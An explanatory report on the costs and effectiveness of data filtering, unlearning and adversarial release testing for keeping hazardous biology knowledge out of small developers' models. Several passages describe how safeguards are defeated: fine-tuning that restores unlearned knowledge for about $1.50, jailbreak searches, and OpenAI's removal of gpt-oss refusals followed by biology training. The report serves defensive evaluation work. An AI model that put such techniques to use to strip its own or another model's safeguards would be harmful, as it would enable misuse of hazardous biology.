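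Whether lost text matters also depends on how much text the developer has to spare. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, each made with a common quality filter that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. With little computing, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Large models even gained from extra documents whose words had been shuffled.

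These results apply when a developer has plenty of computing but not enough data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens might start to beat training on a filtered one at about 10^30 FLOP, some 30 million times what EleutherAI used to train a model. Small developers who train on English web text are far from that point. The DCLM dataset contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer who needs 550 billion can replace whatever a hazard filter removes. A developer with a small corpus in a less common language, or a specialised collection of medical papers, has no spare data and may already be training on every document several times.

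Quality filters also have a different purpose from hazard filters. They remove poor text so the model learns more from the same computing, and a few mistakes in either direction hardly matter. A hazard filter removes text that may be excellent, such as a careful virology paper, to make the model worse at one subject. More computing may make a quality filter unnecessary, but it is no reason to restore the virology papers. If anything, the results with shuffled documents suggest that large models can learn from very poor fragments of text, including those that a hazard filter misses.

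### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that are otherwise harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. As a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

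They tested two methods. In the first, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Both methods leave the rest of the document in place.

To avoid labelling millions of tokens by hand, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. The one they used was built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and has about 16,000 features. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out those related to medicine, about 600 in all. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

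Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents. It combines a language model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on what comes before and after it. They pretrained both models themselves, with half the text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The largest version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large. Pretraining it would take only about a day on one H100 at EleutherAI's speed, but requires more skill than adapting a classifier someone else has trained.

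Token filtering worked much better than document filtering. On medical text, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to match a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders. It needed 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They got slightly worse at biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

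Token filtering is sensitive to labelling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens and training a larger model, but a small developer can't afford the larger model. Coarser labels did less harm. A token classifier trained on Claude's labels for whole sentences or documents filtered almost as well. Token classifiers also became more accurate than the weak model that labelled their training data, but document classifiers did not.

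This would save a small developer a lot of expert time if it held for hazardous biology. But medicine is an easier test, because any strong language model can tell a medical sentence from an unrelated one, while a biosecurity filter has to separate hazardous virology from harmless virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another way to cope with bad labels, using removable weights like those that AE Studio and Anthropic have tried. The method removed knowledge better than filtering did when some labels were wrong. However, more of the knowledge leaked into the other weights in smaller models, so the smallest models would benefit least.

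### When the customers are biologists

A start-up that sells a general chatbot would probably never notice the missing documents, but one that sells to hospitals or biotechnology firms might. Besides the documents about oil prices and basketball, the sample of removed documents includes a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, a report on lung transplant rejection and an explanation of combination antibiotics. Most of the annealing documents that the filters removed were scientific papers. The blocklist alone removed 8.3 million annealing documents. The annealing data contained 31 million papers, so if three-quarters of the documents the blocklist removed were papers, it removed a fifth of all the papers in the data.

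The published tests provide little evidence about what such customers would lose. O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology with high school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues tested virology after using the proxy papers for unlearning. One model's score fell from 52% to 23%, slightly below guessing, while its college biology score hardly changed. Filtering may not do the same damage, but a developer with virologists among its customers is likely to get complaints.

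A developer can limit the loss of useful scientific knowledge in several ways. EleutherAI replaced some of the removed papers with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the annealing data roughly constant. Customers can also paste a paper into the prompt, since filtered models answer well from text they are given, though an attacker can do this too. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could train the removed knowledge back into a separate version for approved users at a reasonable cost. That works only if the company keeps the weights on its own servers. An open-weight developer would give the restored knowledge to everyone, so it has to choose one filtering boundary for all its users.

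### Paying for a second attempt

Filters have failed even at well-funded laboratories. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why. Anthropic discovered that its double-checked filter was worse than useless only after pretraining a model on the filtered data. EleutherAI tried adding deliberately false biology documents to the annealing data, expecting them to make filtered models harder to retrain. The documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

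A small developer with $50,000 for computing could train a model like EleutherAI's once, for about $43,000. If the developer then found that the filter had missed too much hazardous text, it would have to release the model anyway, withhold it, or try unlearning.

A cheap trial run can reduce this risk. Rathi and Radford did many of their comparisons on models with 521 million parameters. Training two of these on 20 tokens per parameter, one with the filter and one without, would take about 32 GPU-hours at EleutherAI's training speed and cost about $90. A pair with 1.8 billion parameters would cost a little over $1,000. Rathi and Radford could learn nothing from multiple-choice tests on models below 1.8 billion parameters, because models that small have learned too little to do well, filtered or not. The developer would instead have to measure how well each model predicts hazardous text, which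 means setting aside some labelled documents.

Nobody yet knows how reliably a small trial predicts a full-sized run. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that sufficiently capable models might learn from the few samples the filter misses. They tested filtering on medicine partly because, even with support from Anthropic's fellowship programme, they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, have also wanted to measure how filtering changes with scale but have lacked the computing power. Until someone does those experiments, a small developer whose filter works in the $90 trial can't be sure it will work in the $43,000 run.

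## Is unlearning a cheaper substitute?

For a start-up that builds on somebody else's model, unlearning is the only way to remove hazardous knowledge from the model itself. One unlearning run on a 7-billion-parameter model costs a few dollars at most. But anyone who has the weights can usually restore the knowledge about as cheaply, so unlearning makes most sense when the developer keeps the weights private.

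### How RMU and circuit breaking work

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP in 2024, scrambles the activations for hazardous text and tries to leave the rest alone. The developer picks one layer and trains the model to minimise this loss:

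loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here x is a passage of text, and h(x) and h₀(x) are its activations in the model being trained and in an untouched copy. The direction u is random and fixed, and c is a large number. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

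For biology, the forget set consists of the proxy papers. Li and colleagues also collected general biology papers for the retain set, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Unlearning worked better when the two sets had little in common, because similar papers could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The choice of Wikitext helps explain why their models lost so much harmless virology, since little in the retain set protected it.

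Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains the model until its activations for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, instead of pushing them toward a random direction as RMU does. The retain term is much like RMU's. Training focuses on the harmful text at first and gradually shifts toward the retain set. The developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters. The method was designed to stop chatbots from giving many kinds of harmful answers, and O'Brien and colleagues applied it to hazardous biology.

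### What a run costs

Circuit breaking took 20 minutes on one A100 for each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each run made 150 updates to the model's weights, using 16 examples per update. EleutherAI's pretraining took about 47,000 times as many GPU-hours. Even on an H100, a newer chip, 20 minutes would cost less than $1 at October 2026 prices.

RMU's cost is in the same range. Li and colleagues computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to run RMU on a 34-billion-parameter model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran RMU on a small model for 500 steps, with four passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step. With the same settings, a model the size of EleutherAI's would need at most about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of its pretraining compute. At a tenth of EleutherAI's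 training speed, this would take two GPU-hours and cost less than $6.

Finding settings that work costs more. Li and colleagues searched over which layer to scramble, how many batches to train on and how large to make α, and settled on an α of 5,000 for one model and 7 for another. Trying every combination of 30 layers, five run lengths and five values of α would take 750 runs. At 20 minutes each, that is 250 GPU-hours, or about $685, plus the time to test the results. The method matters too. When the circuit-breaking researchers tried RMU's loss on Llama 3, training failed to converge. When Lee and colleagues used RMU to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide, its accuracy at addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 62%. It fell only to 80% with a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

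Unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering, because nobody has to classify the rest of the corpus. The RMU run above would use about 2,000 hazardous passages, which developers working on biology can take from the WMDP papers. For another subject, paying two experts to read that many documents would cost around $33,000 by the earlier estimate, thousands of times as much as the unlearning run.

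### How well it works before anyone attacks it

The table gives results from the first version of the WMDP paper, which used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. CUT used the difference between the model's activations when prompted as a novice and when prompted as an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction. Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from two open-weight models. All the tests are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%.

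| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

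Both models' scores on the hazardous subjects dropped nearly to the level of guessing. Yi-34B also lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in computer security, which would make it a poor choice for a company that defends networks. Damage to related subjects varies a lot. When Li and colleagues removed physics from Zephyr-7B, its mathematics scores hardly changed, but removing law cut its jurisprudence score from 71% to 32%.

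Newer methods do somewhat better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that scored lower than RMU on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber and slightly higher on MMLU, for models with 8 and 34 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, with slightly better results on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse results on the completion version.

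Unlearning can also withstand attacks from users who can only send prompts. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for wording that would get Yi-34B to answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 rounds. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 rounds, which took more than seven hours on an A100. However, they tested only one question per subject.

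### How long it lasts

Li and colleagues concluded that their unlearning method did not prevent relearning in open-weight models. When they trained an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text, it recovered its score on WMDP-Cyber.

*Beyond Data Filtering* directly compares unlearning with filtering in 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a model regained its knowledge of biology in 50 training steps, using 13 million tokens of biology text. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens.

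Casper and colleagues reviewed tests across the field and found that developers of new methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test the same methods, even the best withstand only several hundred steps, and the methods that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Methods designed to resist tampering also fail in this way. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one of them, TAR, because it was delicate and took a lot of computing, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's writing. They did try adding adversarial training to circuit breaking, with four extra rounds of optimisation at each step, but it performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone.

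*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of one of EleutherAI's 10,000-step fine-tuning runs at about $50. At that rate, 300 fine-tuning steps would cost about $1.50.

The knowledge can even come back by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on Wikitext, a dataset unrelated to bioweapons, the protection rapidly disappeared. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. This matters to small developers because many of them fine-tune existing models. A start-up could download an unlearned model, train it on customer-service transcripts, and unknowingly restore its knowledge of virology. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore do it after all other training and test the model again after every later change.

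An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain why unlearning is so shallow. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held something useful about Korean that didn't show in its outputs.

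### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This suggested that developers could make unlearning last by training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns the behaviour in those outputs without inheriting the knowledge hidden in the old weights.

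A full distillation takes as many steps as pretraining did. To shorten it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which partly erases the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise, then repairs the damage with distillation. More noise makes the knowledge harder to restore but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing as the retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the data.

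The saving in computing may be smaller than that. Lee and colleagues counted training steps, but in each step of distillation the unlearned model also has to process the text. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds a third to the computation in each step, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107% of retraining. For a model like EleutherAI's, that would be $34,000 to $46,000, about the price of retraining from scratch on filtered data. The method saves money mainly on labels.

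The price is far higher for a start-up that has downloaded a stronger model, because it depends on how much training the original developer did. If the model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, retraining it at EleutherAI's efficiency would cost about $1.4 million, so distilling it would cost more than $1 million even at the lower end of the range. The start-up would also need to find a suitable corpus, since many developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data.

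A much shorter distillation is affordable but less effective. Lee and colleagues tried one on Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B, using around 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as much text as Google had used to pretrain it. This would take about four GPU-hours and cost $11. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model needed more distillation.

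Unlearning is most attractive for developers who already plan to distil a model, for example to make a large open-weight model small enough to run on a phone. Applying unlearning to the large model first adds little cost. But Lee and colleagues got their clearest results with models of 100 and 300 million parameters, so a developer with a bigger model should test how quickly the hazardous knowledge comes back.

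### Storing the knowledge where the developer can delete it

AE Studio and Anthropic have tried the other intermediate route, which is to confine hazardous knowledge to removable weights during pretraining. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues showed in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that a developer can do this by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes one version. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units that do much of the remaining processing. Documents labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other documents, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the model learned to work without them. The rest trained the whole model as normal.

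That last group can include biology text that was mistakenly left unlabelled, but most of what the model learns from that text still goes into the reserved weights, because they already handle the subject. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than a million tokens of it.

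The deletion also lasted much longer than RMU's. The Wikipedia model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens to recover its knowledge of biology, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The method reduced training efficiency by 5–6%, which would cost about $2,400 on a $43,000 run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a version that adds small modules alongside the main network, one for each subject. The developer can let a subject's documents update the main network some of the time. This makes the complete model better at the subject but leaves more of that knowledge in the main network when the developer removes the module.

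A small developer who can afford to pretrain a model can afford these methods. But they don't replace the filter, because someone still has to build a classifier and run it over the corpus to sort the documents. A project that publishes all its weights has no use for a second version with the hazardous knowledge, so the extra 5–6% is worthwhile mainly if the project doesn't trust its labels.

None of this helps a start-up that begins with already trained weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a possible workaround for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks (experts). The developer trains selected experts on hazardous text and trains the others on ordinary text with the selected experts blocked, so that the hazardous knowledge in the others fades. It can then remove the selected experts. The parts of the model that every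 token passes through stay frozen throughout, so they keep any hazardous knowledge they already had. That could make the removed knowledge easier to restore, and a developer would want to know how many training steps restoring it takes before relying on the method for an open release.

### Who should use it

Unlearning suits a company that serves a model through an interface and keeps the weights private. Users can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers that service, in which case it can repeat the unlearning after each customer's training. Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation and suggest giving most users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. This costs a small company little more than storing a second copy. The company still has to watch for misuse, since jailbreaks can recover some unlearned knowledge.

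Unlearning is also a useful addition to filtering. Filtered models can still answer hazardous questions using a paper supplied in the prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to prompts that included example questions and answers. Every defence they tested, including this combination, failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers.

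Li and colleagues argue that unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model before release, so that people who build on the model don't pass that knowledge on unintentionally. But ordinary fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, which weakens this argument. A better argument is that many would-be attackers lack the skill or suitable text to fine-tune a model. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. However, small developers mostly release small models, which are much easier to retrain, and one capable person can publish a restored version for everyone else.

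Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and think the realistic aim is to make that process sufficiently burdensome. They see several ways to improve unlearning, such as running it for much longer, starting it during pretraining, or studying filtered models to learn how a network looks internally when it truly lacks the knowledge. They also warn that post-training methods may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

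For now, a small developer who is going to publish a model anyway loses little by spending a few dollars on unlearning, if the model's users don't need the subjects it damages. But treating the result as proof of safety is dangerous, because an unlearned model can score close to guessing on WMDP-Bio at release and recover most of what it lost after $1.50 of further training.

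## What does adversarial testing before release cost?

For a model with a few billion parameters, computing for release testing costs a few hundred dollars. Staff cost far more, because a developer needs engineers who can get the most out of a model and biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer. Laboratory trials, which measure whether novices do better with an AI model, are too expensive for nearly every small developer; the best-known one cost $1.9 million.

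### Testing what the model could become

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on questions requiring long written answers about biological threats. The version that OpenAI planned to publish scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and trained it further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the first version would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do after further training.

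OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model. Such modifications are common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Deciding how strong an attacker to assume is harder. Tse and colleagues describe a range from ordinary users, who rely on other people's tools, to groups with as much money, data and computing as the original developer. Because a strong group can publish its modified version for others to use, Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. They would also set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

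This standard is hard for a small developer to meet, because the attacker it has to imagine may have much more money than it does. A university group that spent $43,000 on training cannot spend $1 million attacking the result. But an attacker with $1 million would have little reason to start from the university's model if much stronger ones are free to download. This is the main reason to compare a new model with those already available, as well as testing it on its own.

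### What each kind of test costs

Public benchmarks are the cheapest part of adversarial testing. If WMDP-Bio questions average 150 tokens, a model with 6.9 billion parameters can process all 1,200 or so within a few minutes on one H100, even at a tenth of EleutherAI's training speed. Models that reason at length before answering cost more to test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question on a set of difficult science questions in January 2025. At that price, 1,200 questions would cost $360. Eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched o3's score for $0.0004 a question, or about 50 cents for 1,200.

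Tests in which a model uses tools over many steps are affordable too. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / kimi-k2.5* lists a total of $26.58 for 99 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model. Biology tasks of similar length would presumably cost about the same.

Adversarial fine-tuning also takes little computing at this scale. At $50 for a run like EleutherAI's longest, a developer could try ten combinations of data and settings for $500. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that outside researchers used less than $500 of computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5, a large model, in an April 2026 safety evaluation. Getting hazardous text to train on and storing it safely is harder for a small developer.

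Good test questions are expensive to write. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write up more than 100 procedures from their own laboratory work that were not available online, and add errors for the model to diagnose. It kept 52 of the procedures and had 12 other experts answer questions on them for comparison. If each write-up took four hours and each of the 12 experts spent a day on the questions, that is about 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It adds that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, so these tests also stop being useful quickly.

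In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model to find dangerous help that a fixed test would miss. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using versions that answer every request. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, but gives no amounts.

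A trial with human participants comes closest to measuring the actual danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The trial cost $1.9 million, or more than $12,000 per participant, and METR reports that it took four people more than a year.

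For a small developer, such a trial would be a poor use of money even if somebody else paid. The leading models of mid-2025 made no detectable difference to overall success, so a trial of a much weaker model would probably show no effect whether or not its filter worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a cheaper kind of trial, in which novices work at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Paying 100 people $25 an hour for 13 hours each would cost $32,500. In this trial, AI did help novices substantially. Success on computer-based problems may therefore be a poor guide to success in a laboratory, although the two trials also differed in their tasks.

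An outside audit adds a check by people who don't benefit from the release. Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have the weights and be able to examine the model's internal processing, because attackers will have the same access. Sharing the weights is technically easy, but the developer has to find a competent auditor and trust it with an unreleased model. Published prices for such audits are hard to find.

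A modest programme for a 6.9-billion-parameter model might look like this. The hours and rates are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public multiple-choice test | Repeated after every fine-tuning run | Under $5 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Ten runs at $50 | $500 |
| Engineer | Two weeks at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| Biologists for red-teaming | Five people for two days at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
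| Total | | About $16,500 |

Computing makes up 3% of the total. The whole programme would add almost 40% to the cost of a $43,000 training run, which a funded start-up could absorb. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it would cost about 70 times the $230 spent on training. A university, unlike a volunteer project, could greatly reduce the cash cost by using its own staff and biology department.

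### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most thorough published test of this kind is the one Wallace and colleagues ran before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills who could collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU-hours, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 GPU-hours, 23 times as many as EleutherAI needed to train one model.

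Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing power or staff time they used. The paper has five authors, who thank eight other people for help with the training, the evaluations or the outside feedback. They also used training software that OpenAI had built for its own reasoning models, and data left over from earlier projects. A small developer would have to build or buy equivalents.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. For biology, they used specialist material and practice with a web browser, with extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model lagged furthest behind experts.

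They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints.

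The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. That comparison favoured gpt-oss because the researchers lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other models the same way. When they compared the models as published, another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

The study also tested data filtering, with the discouraging result that Casper and colleagues cite. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had reused its GPT-4o filters and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well.

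I don't think this is strong evidence against filtering as EleutherAI practises it. The comparison mainly tested halving some biology data, and a model can still learn a fact from half as many documents. EleutherAI tried to remove nearly every document on the hazardous subject. The result does give small developers a reason to measure the effect of mild filtering before claiming any protection, since it may achieve nothing.

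Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that the filters had removed, though they acknowledge that this might have increased its abilities further. For a developer who relies on filtering, this is probably the most important attack to test, and O'Brien and colleagues did test it.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after this training, and OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision. They caution that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

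Some outside review also took OpenAI time and attention. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. After one recommendation called for further checks on a test about laboratory procedures, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance and reran every model. The review was narrow, since recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for High biological capability but did not share them.

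OpenAI said it invited reviewers to check its experiments rather than repeat them because work on this scale needs infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major laboratories. That supports the objection that testing favours large companies. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browser. Asking the model each question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. A small developer who removes the refusals and adds a search tool may therefore get much of the same information from testing without the expensive training. This is less certain for models with little training after pretraining, because gpt-oss had already had a lot of it and so had less room to improve.

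### Has a smaller developer done the same?

No small developer appears to have published a comparable study in 2025 or 2026, although some may report shorter tests in their model documentation. EleutherAI came closest with its adversarial fine-tuning, but it measured how well a filter holds up rather than what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

The nearest match comes from Thinking Machines, a much richer start-up. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, describes how the company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own evaluations and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models do, and the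 company released the weights.

The fine-tuning seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's, since Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply and does not mention additional training in biology. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) says the model card is much shorter than those he was used to from American AI companies. The programme is still well beyond the means of most small developers. Willison reports that Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 500 times the same estimate for EleutherAI's model.

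### Scaling the tests to the model

Tse and colleagues would scale testing to a model's capability relative to the best closed models. Models that exceed them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Models that match them would need standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. Models well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the community. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context.

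There is a good case for testing weaker models less. Attackers gain little from a weak model when they can already download a stronger one, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks less dangerous capability in smaller models. Difficult tests may also reveal little about a weak model. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only 43% on WMDP-Bio, so testing it on problems that challenge professional virologists would waste the virologists' time.

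*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the related principle that a developer should be able to use the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations. For that to work, researchers need to record the cost of their evaluations as well as the findings. OpenAI's gpt-oss paper and Thinking Machines' account leave out the cost, which makes it hard to know whether a simplified evaluation loses anything important.

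One objection is that small developers won't stay well below the frontier, or at least not below the level at which models become dangerous. Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 75-fold a year just after models first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates the 13-fold trend from 2023.

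These are prices for running models, and a small developer also has to train one. Training and running costs are related, because a model that reaches the same score with fewer parameters is usually cheaper to train as well as to run. But Roodman and Bye think part of the early fall in prices may happen because companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, and lower profit margins don't reduce the cost of training.

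The size of the fall is also disputed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. Removing benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's estimate by 0.49 log points a year, so the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. For release testing, the price per task matters less than whether a small developer can publish a model with the dangerous ability at all.

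Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology by July 2025. If that gap stayed the same and biology kept pace with general ability, a model that anyone could run at home would have reached that level by the summer of 2026. Such a model could still be dangerous, even if the best closed models were well ahead of it by then.

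I would therefore base the amount of testing on a fixed level of hazardous ability, measured after removing the model's refusals, rather than on its distance from the frontier. A small developer could start with a public benchmark and a few fine-tuning runs for about $500 of computing, and pay for biologists only if the scores were high. This rule would also cover a start-up that downloads and fine-tunes a powerful model, since its product could be nearly as capable as the strongest open-weight models even if its training budget were tiny.

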